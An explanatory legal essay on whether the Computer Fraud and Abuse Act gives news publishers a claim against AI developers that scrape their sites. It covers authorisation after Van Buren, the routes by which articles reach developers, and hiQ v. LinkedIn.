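# The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the Scraping of Publishers' Websites for AI

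## The statute and the ways AI developers obtain publishers' content

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main United States federal law against unauthorised access to computers. It is a criminal statute, section 1030 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, but since 1994 it has also let private parties sue. Website owners have long invoked it against scraping, the copying of website content with automated software. AI developers now scrape on a very large scale to train their models and to answer users' questions, and much of the text they want is on the websites of newspapers and other publishers.

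A newspaper whose articles a developer has copied may want to sue over how the developer got them as well as over the copying. The Seattle Times and Newsday, a Long Island daily, are in roughly this position. In September 2026 they sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in New York. In their complaint, *The Seattle Times Company and Newsday LLC v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), they accuse the companies of scraping their sites with bots, or having others do it, and of bypassing their paywalls. The papers make many of these allegations "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what a plaintiff suspects but cannot yet prove.

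The newspapers plead copyright infringement, the removal of copyright notices and bylines, and trademark dilution. They do not plead the CFAA, although an anti-hacking law might seem to forbid getting past a paywall. Whether the CFAA could have helped them depends on the elements of the claim and on how the articles got from the newspapers' servers to the developers'.

### Where the statute came from

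Many accounts of the CFAA start with the film *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager nearly sets off a world war by entering the computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal, which he mistakes for a video game. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* (2020) repeats a report that President Reagan, after seeing the film, asked his advisers whether such a thing could happen. Congress passed its first computer-crime law in 1984. It covered national-security information, financial information and trespass into government computers, and the Justice Department found it too narrow to be of much use. Congress rewrote the law in 1986, and the modern CFAA largely descends from that version.

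Two later amendments matter more to publishers. Until 1994 only prosecutors could enforce the law, as the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) notes in *CFAA Background*. That year Congress added subsection (g), which lets victims sue. In 1996 it widened subsection (a)(2), the ban on obtaining information, which had covered only certain financial and credit records. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added information from government departments and, in paragraph (C), "information from any protected computer". A publisher would base its claim on paragraph (C).

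### The elements of a civil claim

The newest appellate statement of the elements is the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), a decision of the federal appeals court for the western states about an AI shopping assistant. Combined with the text of the statute, it gives a plaintiff five things to show:

1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorisation, or exceeded the access it was authorised to have.
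3. It thereby obtained information.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. The violation caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a one-year period.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) gives much the same list. SCC Online (2026), reporting the same opinion, also lists a requirement that the conduct involve an interstate or foreign communication. Congress deleted that requirement in 2008, and a scraper using the internet would usually have met it anyway.

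Intent is rarely an obstacle to a claim against a scraper. In 1986 Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in subsection (a)(2) to spare people whose access was, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's words, "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless". A crawler that requests a million pages does so because somebody built it to. A plaintiff under (a)(2)(C) also doesn't have to prove that the defendant meant any harm. Even under an older provision that did require damage, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that only the access had to be intentional. Morris was a graduate student whose "worm" had crashed computers across the early internet.

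A publisher can easily satisfy the third and fourth elements. The information need not be secret or valuable, so a headline would qualify. A "protected" computer need not have a password or any other security. The term includes any computer "used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication", and the Congressional Research Service reports that courts read this to cover any computer with an internet connection. The Supreme Court took the same view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA)*, where it described the ban as covering, at a minimum, "all information from all computers that connect to the Internet". A newspaper's web server clearly qualifies. A server in London or Toronto can also qualify, because in 2001 Congress extended the definition to foreign computers whose use affects American commerce.

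Because of this breadth, liability depends almost entirely on the second element, authorisation. Anyone who opens a news site intentionally obtains information from a protected computer, and only authorisation keeps that reader from violating the Act. Congress did not define "without authorization", but it defined "exceeds authorized access" as entering a computer with permission and then obtaining information there that the person "is not entitled so to obtain". Courts have disagreed about both phrases for decades. Since *Van Buren*, the dispute has largely been about whether a gate was up or down, meaning whether the person could access the computer, or the relevant part of it, at all.

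Proving enough loss is the other serious hurdle. A private plaintiff must suffer "damage or loss", and the conduct must also involve one of five listed factors. Four of them concern medical care, physical injury, public health or safety, and certain government computers, so a newspaper must rely on the fifth, a loss of at least $5,000. Which costs count towards that amount is hard to argue. The plaintiff must also sue within two years of the act or of discovering the damage, which makes it harder for a publisher to sue over articles that a developer may have scraped before 2020.

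Other parts of the statute could apply in unusual cases. If bots made a news site unavailable, the publisher might turn to subsection (a)(5), which covers damage to a computer. The statute defines "damage" to include any impairment to the availability of data or a system. Ordinary scraping leaves the site running and its articles in place, so (a)(2)(C) remains the natural fit.

The words a civil plaintiff relies on also define a crime. Obtaining information in breach of (a)(2) carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, and up to five years if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private financial gain, as most AI companies would have. The Congressional Research Service, citing the law professor Orin Kerr, notes that courts generally read a federal statute the same way in civil and criminal cases. A judge who accepts a publisher's broad reading of "authorisation" against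 OpenAI therefore also allows prosecutors to charge more people, including some who have only ignored a website's terms of service.

### A law about computers, not works

Copyright applies to copies of a work wherever they are, while the CFAA covers access to a computer, largely regardless of what the computer holds.

The CFAA has no equivalent of fair use, AI developers' best-known defence to copyright claims. Fair use permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted works, and judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. AI developers argue that training is a "transformative" use, because a model learns patterns and does not republish the articles. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in a 2026 survey of scraping law, described the question as open and highly contested, and discussed fair use only as an answer to copyright claims. Under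 section 1030(a)(2)(C), liability is complete once the defendant has obtained the information, however transformative its later use, so a developer could win on fair use and still face the CFAA claim.

A publisher does not need to own what the scraper took to sue under the CFAA. The statute gives the right to sue to "any person who suffers damage or loss", which will usually be whoever runs the computer. This is useful to a newspaper, whose site may carry agency reports and freelance pieces in which others hold the copyright. Other websites have the same problem. When Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic in June 2025 for taking its users' posts, it brought no copyright claim because, as Ropes & Gray points out, it does not own the copyright in those posts. It relied on contract and other state-law claims, not on the CFAA. The CFAA also covers facts, which are "information" although copyright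 does not protect them.

The CFAA does not help a publisher when the developer's access was lawful. If the archive was open to the developer, it can copy everything and build a competing product without violating (a)(2)(C), whether or not the copying infringes copyright. A freelance author whose article a scraper takes from a newspaper's server holds a copyright but does not own the server, and would struggle to show the kind of loss the statute recognizes.

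### The barriers on a publisher's website

Because authorisation is the central issue, it matters what, if anything, restricted the developer's access to the article. A crawler is a program that requests web pages automatically, often by following links from one page to the next. Most crawlers send a name with each request, which lets the site recognise them, although an operator can send a false one.

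The weakest way to keep crawlers out is robots.txt, a small text file in which a publisher asks named crawlers to stay away from some or all of its site. Newsday uses its file to tell OpenAI and Common Crawl, a large web archive, not to crawl its site. Ropes & Gray stresses that the file cannot enforce anything. A crawler that ignores it receives the page like any other visitor. Many publishers also add a prohibition to their terms of service, which does not physically block requests either. The Seattle Times, for example, forbids the use of its content for training or "grounding" any AI, and separately forbids scraping.

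The walls that readers encounter come in roughly three strengths. A registration wall withholds the article until the visitor opens a free account. A metered paywall gives every visitor some free articles and then asks for payment. The Seattle Times allowed 15 free page views when it introduced its meter in 2013 and now allows one. A hard paywall serves articles only to subscribers who have logged in. Newsday moved from a meter to what it calls a "complete hard gate" in August 2022 and, by its own account, has since made none of its own editorial text available to non-subscribers. The two papers, which are suing together, therefore have quite different barriers. The date of a scrape could also matter as much as its method, since an article that a bot collected from Newsday in 2021 came from behind a meter.

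### Routes from publisher to developer

Liability under the CFAA depends on someone having accessed a particular computer, whereas an unlicensed copy can infringe copyright no matter who made the first copy. A publisher bringing a CFAA claim therefore has to know how its articles reached the AI developer. There are at least eight routes, and on several of them the developer's machines never contact the publisher's.

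The simplest way for a developer to obtain publishers' content is to run its own crawler. The Seattle Times and Newsday describe three that OpenAI operates. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training, OAI-SearchBot supports ChatGPT's search features, and ChatGPT-User visits pages when a user's question may require live information. The newspapers allege that OpenAI did not support robots.txt requests until August 2023, years after it had trained its first three GPT models on pages scraped by bots it never disclosed. GPT-2's training data came from 45 million links that Reddit users had posted and approved, and seattletimes.com ranked 221st on OpenAI's published list of top sources.

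A developer can also get text from an archive that another organisation compiled by scraping websites. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, saves the full code of each page it visits. According to the two papers, its archive contains a substantial amount of paywalled content, and OpenAI trained on it. If so, Common Crawl's software accessed the newspapers' servers, and OpenAI obtained the articles from Common Crawl. A CFAA claim against OpenAI would then need a theory that makes the company liable for Common Crawl's access.

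Search indexes make the same difficulty worse, because publishers mostly want search engines to visit. The regional papers allege in their complaint that AI answers have cut off search traffic they had depended on. They also allege that Microsoft gave OpenAI a copy of the index behind its Bing search engine and built special crawlers for OpenAI. For the index, at least, the publisher may have welcomed the original visit and may object only to what Microsoft did with the results.

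Data resellers sell such second-hand access. In October 2025 Reddit sued SerpApi, which sells search-engine results in machine-readable form, and the AI search company Perplexity. According to *How Artificial Intelligence is Shaping Web Scraping Litigation* (2026), by the law firm ZwillGen, Reddit alleges that the defendants evaded its request limits and bot tests and masked their identities. Google later sued SerpApi as well. Both plaintiffs relied on copyright law's ban on circumventing technical protections, and ZwillGen asks whether that ban is becoming the "CFAA by another name".

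Live retrieval happens after training. When a user asks a question, the system searches a stored index or the live web, adds the text it finds to the prompt, and has the model write an answer from both. An article can therefore appear in an answer even if the model never trained on it. For a CFAA plaintiff, this route has a practical advantage over old training scrapes because a direct fetch sends a new request to the publisher's server. The publisher can look for that request in its logs, and the request is likely to fall within the two-year limit. If the system answers from a stored index or a third party's search results, there may be no new request to find.

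A browser agent sends requests from the user's own computer. Perplexity's assistant, for example, works inside the company's Comet browser. It takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion (excerpted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). If a reader had such an agent open and summarise a newspaper article, the request would reach the newspaper's server from that reader's browser. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the Ninth Circuit concluded that on these facts the user, not Perplexity, had probably accessed Amazon's computers.

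A subscriber's account gives access to content behind even a hard paywall. A developer or its contractor could buy a subscription and copy whatever the login reveals, or could use someone else's password. The law treats these differently because the publisher gave the paying customer access. The best-known scraping dispute involving accounts, between LinkedIn and the data company hiQ, arose outside publishing. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court found, as a matter of contract, that hiQ had likely broken LinkedIn's user agreement, in part by using fake profiles.

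Pirate libraries matter most to publishers of books and journals. These are unauthorised online collections, such as Library Genesis, from which anyone can download complete works. In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case book authors had brought in California, Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Those files came from the pirates' computers or from other people sharing them. A publisher has a copyright claim over such downloads, but under the CFAA it could not identify any computer of its own that Anthropic had entered to get them.

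## What "without authorization" means

The CFAA does not define "without authorization", so judges have had to work out who has permission to enter a computer and what can revoke it. Publishers mostly want to know whether words alone, such as terms of service, can do so. If breaking terms like those of the Seattle Times made a visit unauthorised, the newspaper would have established the hardest part of a CFAA claim against any developer that ignored them. Twenty years ago, a publisher's lawyer could have argued with some confidence that breaking such terms was enough.

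### Early rulings in favour of website owners

The most helpful precedents came out of a dispute between two companies that sold school trips. EF Cultural Travel let anyone look up its tour prices online. Explorica, a new rival with several former EF employees on its staff, hired the consultancy Zefer to write a scraper that collected the prices in bulk so that Explorica could undercut them. An Explorica executive who had worked for EF explained EF's tour codes to Zefer.

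In *EF Cultural Travel v. Explorica* (2001) the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, upheld an injunction against the scraping, relying on a confidentiality agreement that the executive had signed with EF. Anyone could have looked up every price by hand, but the judges thought Explorica had probably exceeded its authorised access by using EF's confidential know-how to build the tool. EF brought the claim under subsection (a)(4), a neighbouring fraud provision that contains the same phrase.

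In *EF Cultural Travel v. Zefer* (2003), the court needed a different rule because Zefer had signed nothing. The trial judge had asked whether the scraping went beyond what EF could reasonably expect of its visitors. The First Circuit rejected that test as too vague and remarked that a site owner who wants to ban scrapers can say so on the site. EF had not done so, and the injunction applied to Zefer only in that Zefer could not help Explorica evade it. The remark therefore did not decide the case, but it suggested that website owners could easily ban scraping in their terms of service and sue whoever ignored the ban.

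Other appeals courts also read the law broadly in cases against employees. In *International Airport Centers v. Citrin* (2006), the Seventh Circuit held that an employee lost his authority to use a company laptop when he turned against the company. Prosecutors went further against Lori Drew, who had used a fake MySpace account to bully a teenage girl who later killed herself. Reason (2021) recounts that they charged Drew under the CFAA because the fake account broke MySpace's terms, and won a conviction in 2008. A judge threw it out the next year, objecting that the prosecutors' theory turned a breach of contract into a crime.

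### The narrow readings

The Drew case showed what the broad reading could do to ordinary internet users, and several courts soon rejected that reading. David Nosal had left the executive search firm Korn/Ferry and persuaded former colleagues to send him names and contact details from its confidential database. The colleagues had valid logins, but company policy forbade them to disclose the data. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit held that they had not exceeded their authorised access, because the phrase covers restrictions on access to information, not on its use. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote that, under the government's theory, people could commit a federal crime by describing themselves too flatteringly on a dating site that forbids false information.

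The court also warned against reading the CFAA as "an expansive misappropriation statute", a phrase the Ninth Circuit repeated in 2026 when it ruled against Amazon. A publisher that sues under the CFAA over copied articles comes close to asking for that reading.

Publishers have filed most of their suits against AI companies in New York, where *United States v. Valle* (2015) binds the federal trial courts. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, looked up a woman he knew in a police database for no police purpose. The Second Circuit found both sides' readings of "exceeds authorized access" plausible, so it had to resolve the doubt in his favour and reversed his computer conviction. Under the reading it adopted, an insider breaks the law by entering an area of the computer that his authorisation does not cover. Valle had permission to search the database, so his motive did not matter.

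*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) dealt directly with websites' terms of service. Academic researchers wanted to create fake profiles on hiring sites, which the sites' terms forbade, to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. Fearing prosecution, they sued the government before starting. Judge John Bates, of the federal trial court in Washington, D.C., concluded that breaking the terms would not violate the CFAA, partly because visitors rarely read such terms and site owners can change them whenever they like. He then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. The ruling does not bind other courts, but the case is closer to a publisher's situation than the cases about employees.

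### Van Buren v. United States

Paul Ohm's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* describes a disagreement among the appeals courts that had lasted more than a decade when the Supreme Court took it up in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, asked a local man named Andrew Albo for a loan. Albo secretly recorded the request and reported it, and the FBI used him to see how far Van Buren would go. Albo offered about $5,000 for a search of the state's licence-plate database, supposedly to check that a woman he had met at a strip club was not an undercover officer. Van Buren ran the search from his patrol car with his own valid login, although his training had taught him not to use the database for personal purposes. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

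The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion depended largely on the word "so" in the definition of "exceeds authorized access", which covers information that a person "is not entitled so to obtain". The government argued that "so" covered the manner and circumstances in which someone obtained the information. Barrett read it as referring back to the method already mentioned in the definition, which is using a computer that one may access. On her reading, an employee who may open Folder Y commits no offence by opening it for a bad reason, but she does commit one by opening Folder X, which is closed to her, even if she could have got the same papers by asking the personnel department.

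In Van Buren v. United States, the Supreme Court treated the statute's two phrases alike. Someone acts "without authorization" by entering a computer with no permission at all, and "exceeds authorized access" by entering a part of the computer that is off limits to them. In both cases the Court asked whether the person could enter the system, or the area within it, which it called a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry. Van Buren could enter the licence-plate database, so he did not exceed authorized access.

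Barrett added that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". An employee who read the news on a work computer, against company rules, would commit a crime. So might someone who used a pseudonym on Facebook, since many websites allow access only to people who agree to their terms of service. Barrett doubted that employers' rules could count under the statute while websites' rules did not.

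Justice Clarence Thomas, in a dissent joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Samuel Alito, relied on the ordinary idea that people may use someone else's property only for the purposes the owner allows. A valet, for example, may park a car but not take it for a joyride.

In footnote 8, the majority declined to decide whether the gates inquiry depends only on "technological (or 'code-based') limitations on access" or also on "limits contained in contracts or policies". An article on JD Supra illustrates the difference with files on a shared drive. An employee who opens them by spoofing a colleague's login has plainly got past a gate. It is less clear whether she has done so if the drive is open to her and only a rule in the staff handbook prohibits access.

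The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Supreme Court Narrowed the CFAA*, found the footnote confusing because he thought the Court had just answered the question it left open. His confusion is understandable, since only a policy prohibited Van Buren's search. But that policy restricted his reasons for using a database he was otherwise free to search, so the Court did not have to say what would follow if a policy had barred him from the database altogether.

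### Terms that ban AI training

*Van Buren* most weakens bans on AI training, the terms that publishers now care about most. These bans restrict what a developer does with an article after obtaining it. Even the government, which argued for the broad reading, conceded that the clause did not cover later misuse of information. A developer that opened a page it was allowed to open and later trained a model on the text would therefore not exceed its authorised access, even under the reading the Court rejected.

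A publisher might try to get around this by forbidding anyone to *access* the site for the purpose of training AI. Barrett anticipated such wording with the example of two police departments, one that forbids officers to use a database for private purposes and another that forbids them to use information from it for private purposes. The government's reading would criminalize an officer's conduct only in the first department, and she thought it implausible that Congress would let so much depend on private drafting. The publisher's reworded term still permits access and restricts its purpose, as the Georgia policy did. A ban on "grounding", meaning the use of articles to support a chatbot's answers, fails for the same reason.

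The Seattle Times separately forbids scraping, so a person may open an article in a browser but not with a script. That rule fits fairly well with the government's losing argument about "manner or circumstances". A publisher could answer that a bot is a different visitor that never had permission. That would move the claim from "exceeds authorized access" to "without authorization", but the Court applied the same test to both phrases, and anyone who requests the page can open it. The publisher would still have to show that its terms can make access unauthorized when its server does not block it.

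If words alone can make access unauthorized, the most promising term would exclude a visitor completely, for example by saying that OpenAI and its contractors may not enter the site for any reason. Such a term would apply whatever the visitor's motive or method, but whether it works depends on footnote 8.

### The charging policy and the rule of lenity

After *Van Buren*, the Justice Department revised its charging policy, which had said only that prosecution "may not be warranted" when someone merely broke a website's terms. In May 2022 it told prosecutors to bring "exceeds authorized access" cases only where code or configuration, rather than a contract or terms of service, divides the computer into areas. It kept a narrow exception for agreements that bar a person from particular files or accounts in all circumstances. It also said it would treat permission as ended once the owner had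 expressly revoked it, for instance in a clear written demand that the person received and understood.

This policy does not bind a publisher bringing a civil suit, and a later administration can withdraw it. Judges also decline to read a criminal law broadly just because the government promises to enforce it sparingly. The Second Circuit said so in *Valle*, and the Supreme Court was not reassured by the older policy.

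Under the rule of lenity, if a criminal statute is still ambiguous after a court has studied its words, structure and purpose, the court adopts the reading that favours the defendant. The rationale is that people deserve fair warning of what is a crime, and that legislators, not judges, should create crimes. The rule decided *Valle*. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said it did not need the rule because the text was clear enough.

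Courts give the CFAA's words the same meaning in civil and criminal cases, so the rule also applies when a publisher sues. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning for another statute with both criminal and civil uses in *Leocal v. Ashcroft* (2004), and the Ninth Circuit applied it to the CFAA in Amazon's suit against Perplexity. The judges said they would hesitate to adopt Amazon's reading even if it were reasonable, partly because Amazon's customers might then face criminal liability for helping Perplexity's assistant get into the site.

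Publishers' terms raise a similar problem. If a term against AI use could make access unauthorised, a subscriber who opened an article to paste it into a chatbot might be committing a federal crime. Lenity does not help a defendant whose conduct the statute clearly covers, such as someone who breaks a password. But where a publisher's claim depends on a question as unsettled as the one in footnote 8, the developer has a strong argument that the doubt should be resolved in its favour.

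### Appeals courts and the open footnote

Appeals courts have approached the question in the footnote several times since the start of 2025, but none of the main rulings has settled it for websites. In the Second Circuit's *USA v. Cuomo* (2025), the defendant ran a business that found out where debtors worked. His staff started unemployment claims in the debtors' names on New York State's website, which then displayed each debtor's latest employer. Cuomo argued that the site had no gate because anyone could create an account. The judges found a code-based gate because the state's mainframe released work records only to users who supplied a valid social security number and address, and they did not decide the footnote's question. They also repeated *Valle*'s definition of authorisation as "permission or power granted by authority", which a publisher could quote in its favour.

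Both sides can quote the Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware. Its decision in *NRA Group v. Durenleau* concerned two employees of a debt-collection firm, one of whom had used the other's password in breach of company rules. According to Sidley's *Van Buren in Action* (2025), the court held that employees with legitimate access do not violate the CFAA by breaking computer-use policies, absent "evidence of code-based hacking". The law firm Proskauer reports that the court amended its opinion in October 2025 without changing the result, and refused to rehear the case. NRA Group then argued to the Supreme Court, in its *Application to Recall and Stay Mandate to Justice Alito* (2025), that the statute does not require code-based hacking.

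Two months after amending that opinion, the Third Circuit was more cautious in *United States of America v. Frances M. Eddings* (2025). The case arose from a charity's pay dispute with Jude Denis, who had worked there for about a week. The charity had put a link on her computer that opened a board member's email account. After she turned down further work, she used the link to read his messages and download documents, and her friend Frances Eddings threatened to publish thousands of them unless the charity paid. A jury convicted both women. The Third Circuit vacated Eddings's conviction because Denis's resignation did not by itself withdraw her permission, and the charity did nothing to withdraw it until it disabled the link.

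The judges limited this holding, citing footnote 8 to leave open whether an employer could end permission by contract. They also rejected Eddings's argument that the charity had to lock Denis out, suggesting that "nothing more than an email" might have been enough. The two rulings are compatible because *Durenleau* concerned rules on how people with permission may behave, while *Eddings* concerned whether the permission still existed. A publisher would want a court to see its ban on a named AI company as a question of whether permission exists, as in *Eddings*.

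The Ninth Circuit might have decided whose permission counts in the Amazon case. Amazon had told Perplexity more than once to keep its AI products out of the store. According to the JOLT Digest, the trial judge relied on an older case about Facebook accounts and held that Perplexity lost its right of access when Amazon revoked permission, whatever Amazon's customers wanted. The appeals court vacated the order on the separate question of who had accessed the computers, so it did not need to decide whose permission counted.

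### Should contract terms count?

The best argument for publishers starts from the ordinary meaning of permission. An owner can refuse entry with a sign as well as with a lock, and a person who walks past the sign has no permission even if the door is open. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly in *Eddings*. It said that access is entering a computer and authorisation is permission to enter, so someone may have access without authorisation. The judges thought the statute's separate ban on trafficking in passwords would make little sense if anyone able to log in were authorised. Congress expressly forbade bypassing technical barriers in the anti-circumvention rule it added to copyright law in 1998, but the CFAA has no such wording. A term that shuts a named company out entirely also seems to meet the Supreme Court's test, under which a company either may enter or may not.

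The digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025) set out the reply in a brief to the Third Circuit in a scraping dispute between the airline Ryanair and Booking.com. It argued that "authorization" has a technical meaning in a statute about computers, namely the step at which a system checks a user's credentials and grants or refuses access. The Supreme Court pointed towards this meaning when it mentioned authentication in footnote 9 of *Van Buren*, but did not adopt it outright. On this view, a gate stands for a system that grants or denies entry, so a page that a server sends to everyone has no gate.

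The group also objects that people would not have fair warning of what is criminal. Suppose a bank displays a notice that only account holders may use its website, and a woman logs in with her husband's password, at his request, to pay a bill. If ignoring the notice makes her access "without authorization", she may have committed a crime defined by the bank's web team. A newspaper could likewise change what is criminal by editing its terms overnight.

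For ordinary terms of service, the reply seems stronger. They sit behind a link that a crawler's operator may never open, and the statute punishes only intentional access without authorization. The Supreme Court's worry about private parties drafting criminal law also applies fully to them. The comparison to a sign on an open door is weaker than it looks, because a publisher's server responds to each request by sending the article. *Eddings* does not resolve these problems, because it concerned a private email account that the owner had opened to one person. The Third Circuit noted that its approach matched Orin Kerr's theory of trespass norms, under which an owner who lends someone an account can revoke that permission by telling them.

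An individual warning is harder to dismiss, because the recipient cannot claim ignorance. In *Power Ventures* (2016) the Ninth Circuit held a company liable for continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter, but in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022) it doubted that such a letter could make it unauthorized to visit a page open to the public. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the trial judge in the Ryanair case took a middle position, finding that after a cease-and-desist letter the CFAA protects information that anyone could obtain with a free account. He still threw out Ryanair's jury verdict for lack of $5,000 in losses. A publisher that wants to rely on footnote 8 would thus do better to write to the AI company than to add to its terms. The terms may still bind a developer as a contract. The Ninth Circuit told Amazon that its ruling left the company free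 to regulate access to its store through private terms of service.

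## Scraping pages that are open to everyone

A publisher's best chance of withdrawing permission by words alone is to write to a named AI company, but the chance is poor if the article is free. A publisher that posts a story on the open web sends it to any browser or crawler that requests it, without requiring a login or checking who is there. It usually wants strangers to visit, because free pages earn advertising money and bring in readers from search engines. Under the Supreme Court's gates test, the question is whether a visitor can enter, and anyone can enter an open page. To use the CFAA, the publisher has to argue that a page open to everyone is closed to one company. LinkedIn made that argument against a small firm, hiQ Labs, and the Ninth Circuit twice doubted it.

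### hiQ v. LinkedIn

LinkedIn, which had more than 500 million members when the dispute began, lets members choose who can see their profiles. The case concerned only profiles visible to anyone with a web browser. hiQ used bots to copy names, job titles, work histories and skills from those profiles, and sold analysis of them to employers, including eBay and Capital One. According to Judge Marsha Berzon's 2022 opinion in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation*, hiQ's Keeper product was supposed to identify the employees whom other companies were most likely to recruit, and its Skill Mapper product summarised the skills of a whole workforce.

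LinkedIn did little about hiQ's scraping for some years. Its employees attended hiQ's conferences from 2015 onwards, and one of them won an award there. In May 2017, LinkedIn sent hiQ a cease-and-desist letter, warning that any further access to LinkedIn's data would violate the CFAA and several other laws, and that the company had set up systems to detect and block hiQ's scraping. Within about a month, LinkedIn's chief executive talked on television about new products built on the same data.

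hiQ sued first. A federal trial judge in San Francisco ordered LinkedIn to withdraw the letter and to remove any technical barrier between hiQ and the public profiles while the case went on. The CFAA therefore came into the appeal as a defence. hiQ accused LinkedIn of wrongly interfering with its customer contracts, and LinkedIn replied that all scraping after the letter broke federal law, so hiQ had no right to continue. Because hiQ risked going out of business and LinkedIn had much less at stake, the appeal judges asked only whether hiQ had raised "serious questions", which is easier than showing that it would probably win.

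The Ninth Circuit ruled for hiQ in September 2019. In 2021 the Supreme Court set that ruling aside and told the appeals court to reconsider in light of *Van Buren*. The appeals court reached the same result in April 2022.

### Three kinds of computer

LinkedIn relied on earlier Ninth Circuit rulings that "without authorization" means without permission. On that reading, the letter ended hiQ's authorisation. Berzon answered that those rulings concerned computers that nobody could use without an account. She wrote that authorisation is "an affirmative notion", which implies that the owner admits some people and not others. Where everyone may come in by default, people would ordinarily say that an excluded visitor had been banned, as when a shopping mall bars a customer, not that the visitor lacked authorisation.

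Berzon also drew on the history of the Act. In 1984 its sponsors compared the offence to breaking and entering, and the computers it then covered were all closed to the public. When Congress widened the law in 1996, the Senate Judiciary Committee said it wanted to protect the privacy and confidentiality of information. LinkedIn had a good reply, which was that in the same year Congress limited a neighbouring paragraph to "nonpublic" government computers but did not put that word in (a)(2)(C). This suggests that (a)(2)(C) covers public computers too. Berzon said Congress used the word to make clear that someone allowed to use an agency's public website could still be guilty of entering its closed systems. Her reading explains why the word appears in the neighbouring paragraph better than it explains why (a)(2)(C) lacks it, and a court outside the Ninth Circuit might give LinkedIn's point more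 weight.

From the text and the history she derived three kinds of computer system:

1. Computers open to the general public, which nobody needs permission to use.
2. Computers that require permission, where the visitor has it.
3. Computers that require permission, where the visitor does not have it, or does not have it for the part in question.

Only a visitor to the third kind breaks the law. Berzon placed public LinkedIn profiles in the first kind, where she thought the idea of access "without authorization" did not apply. *Van Buren*, which describes access in terms of gates that are up or down, strengthened her view because a computer that hosts public pages "has erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". She added that a public website may still contain closed areas, and that entering those without permission would violate the Act.

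On this reasoning, a free news article belongs in the first category, and the usual warnings to crawlers would not change that. LinkedIn had done more to keep scrapers out than most publishers do. Its robots.txt file prohibited bots except those with its permission, such as Google's, and its systems blocked about 95 million automated scraping attempts a day. LinkedIn had also written to hiQ directly.

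A publisher trying to get around the opinion might cite a passage that Berzon quoted from a congressional report on the Stored Communications Act, a privacy law with nearly identical wording. According to the report, a person may reasonably treat a communication as public if they reach it without encountering "any warnings, encryptions, password requests" or similar signs of privacy. The publisher could argue that a notice to AI companies is a warning, but LinkedIn's letter was a very explicit warning and did not change the result.

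The publisher could more usefully point out that the court settled little. Berzon wrote that scraping public data was "likely" lawful under the CFAA and that hiQ had raised a serious question, but she did not hold that a website owner can never win such a claim.

### Information monopolies and ownership

hiQ had also argued that search engines and academic researchers scrape too, and that companies already sitting on large collections of data should not decide who else may use them. The judges agreed that the public interest favoured hiQ. If companies like LinkedIn could exclude anyone they liked from "data that the companies do not own" but publish and exploit themselves, they might create information monopolies. There was some evidence that LinkedIn wanted to exclude a competitor, since it had since launched a product that resembled Skill Mapper.

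Newspapers can fairly say that this does not describe them. LinkedIn's members own their profiles and give the site only a non-exclusive licence, whereas a newspaper pays reporters and owns most of what they write. A newspaper that withholds its report of a council meeting also does not stop anyone else from reporting on the meeting.

The difference in ownership between LinkedIn and publishers probably matters less than publishers would like. The judges raised the worry about monopolies when they asked whether an injunction would serve the public, after they had already sorted computers into three kinds. Berzon mentioned ownership again in her conclusion on the CFAA, observing that LinkedIn neither owned the data nor had marked it as private with an authorisation system. A publisher could argue that either ownership or an authorisation system is enough. But subsection (a)(2)(C) covers "information"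 regardless of who owns it. A court that treated an open page as closed because the publisher owned its contents would be using the CFAA to protect works, and the Ninth Circuit has refused to treat the Act as a misappropriation law.

Berzon suggested other claims for victims of scraping, including copyright, breach of contract and trespass to chattels, a tort that protects movable property. As an example of a copyright claim, she cited *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), in which a New York court rejected a fair-use defence from a company that scraped and aggregated news articles.

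LinkedIn also complained that the ruling would force websites either to leave their servers open to abuse or to put everything behind passwords. The judges accepted that companies have a real interest in stopping attacks and abusive users, and noted that the injunction still allowed anti-bot measures against them. When LinkedIn complained about free riders, the judges replied that it could stop offering public profiles, although that might cost it money. Newsday has since stopped making its own articles public. A small local site that depends on search traffic may not be able to afford to do the same.

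### How the case ended

hiQ won both appeals and lost the case. In August 2022 the trial court lifted the injunction, because LinkedIn had shown that hiQ no longer had an ongoing business. That autumn the court turned to LinkedIn's contract claim, as Neuburger (2022) explains in *Court Finds hiQ Breached LinkedIn’s Terms Prohibiting Scraping*. hiQ had accepted LinkedIn's User Agreement, which forbids scraping. It argued that the agreement contradicted itself by also telling members that others might copy what they posted. The judge was not persuaded, since warning members about copying does not give anyone permission to copy by forbidden means.

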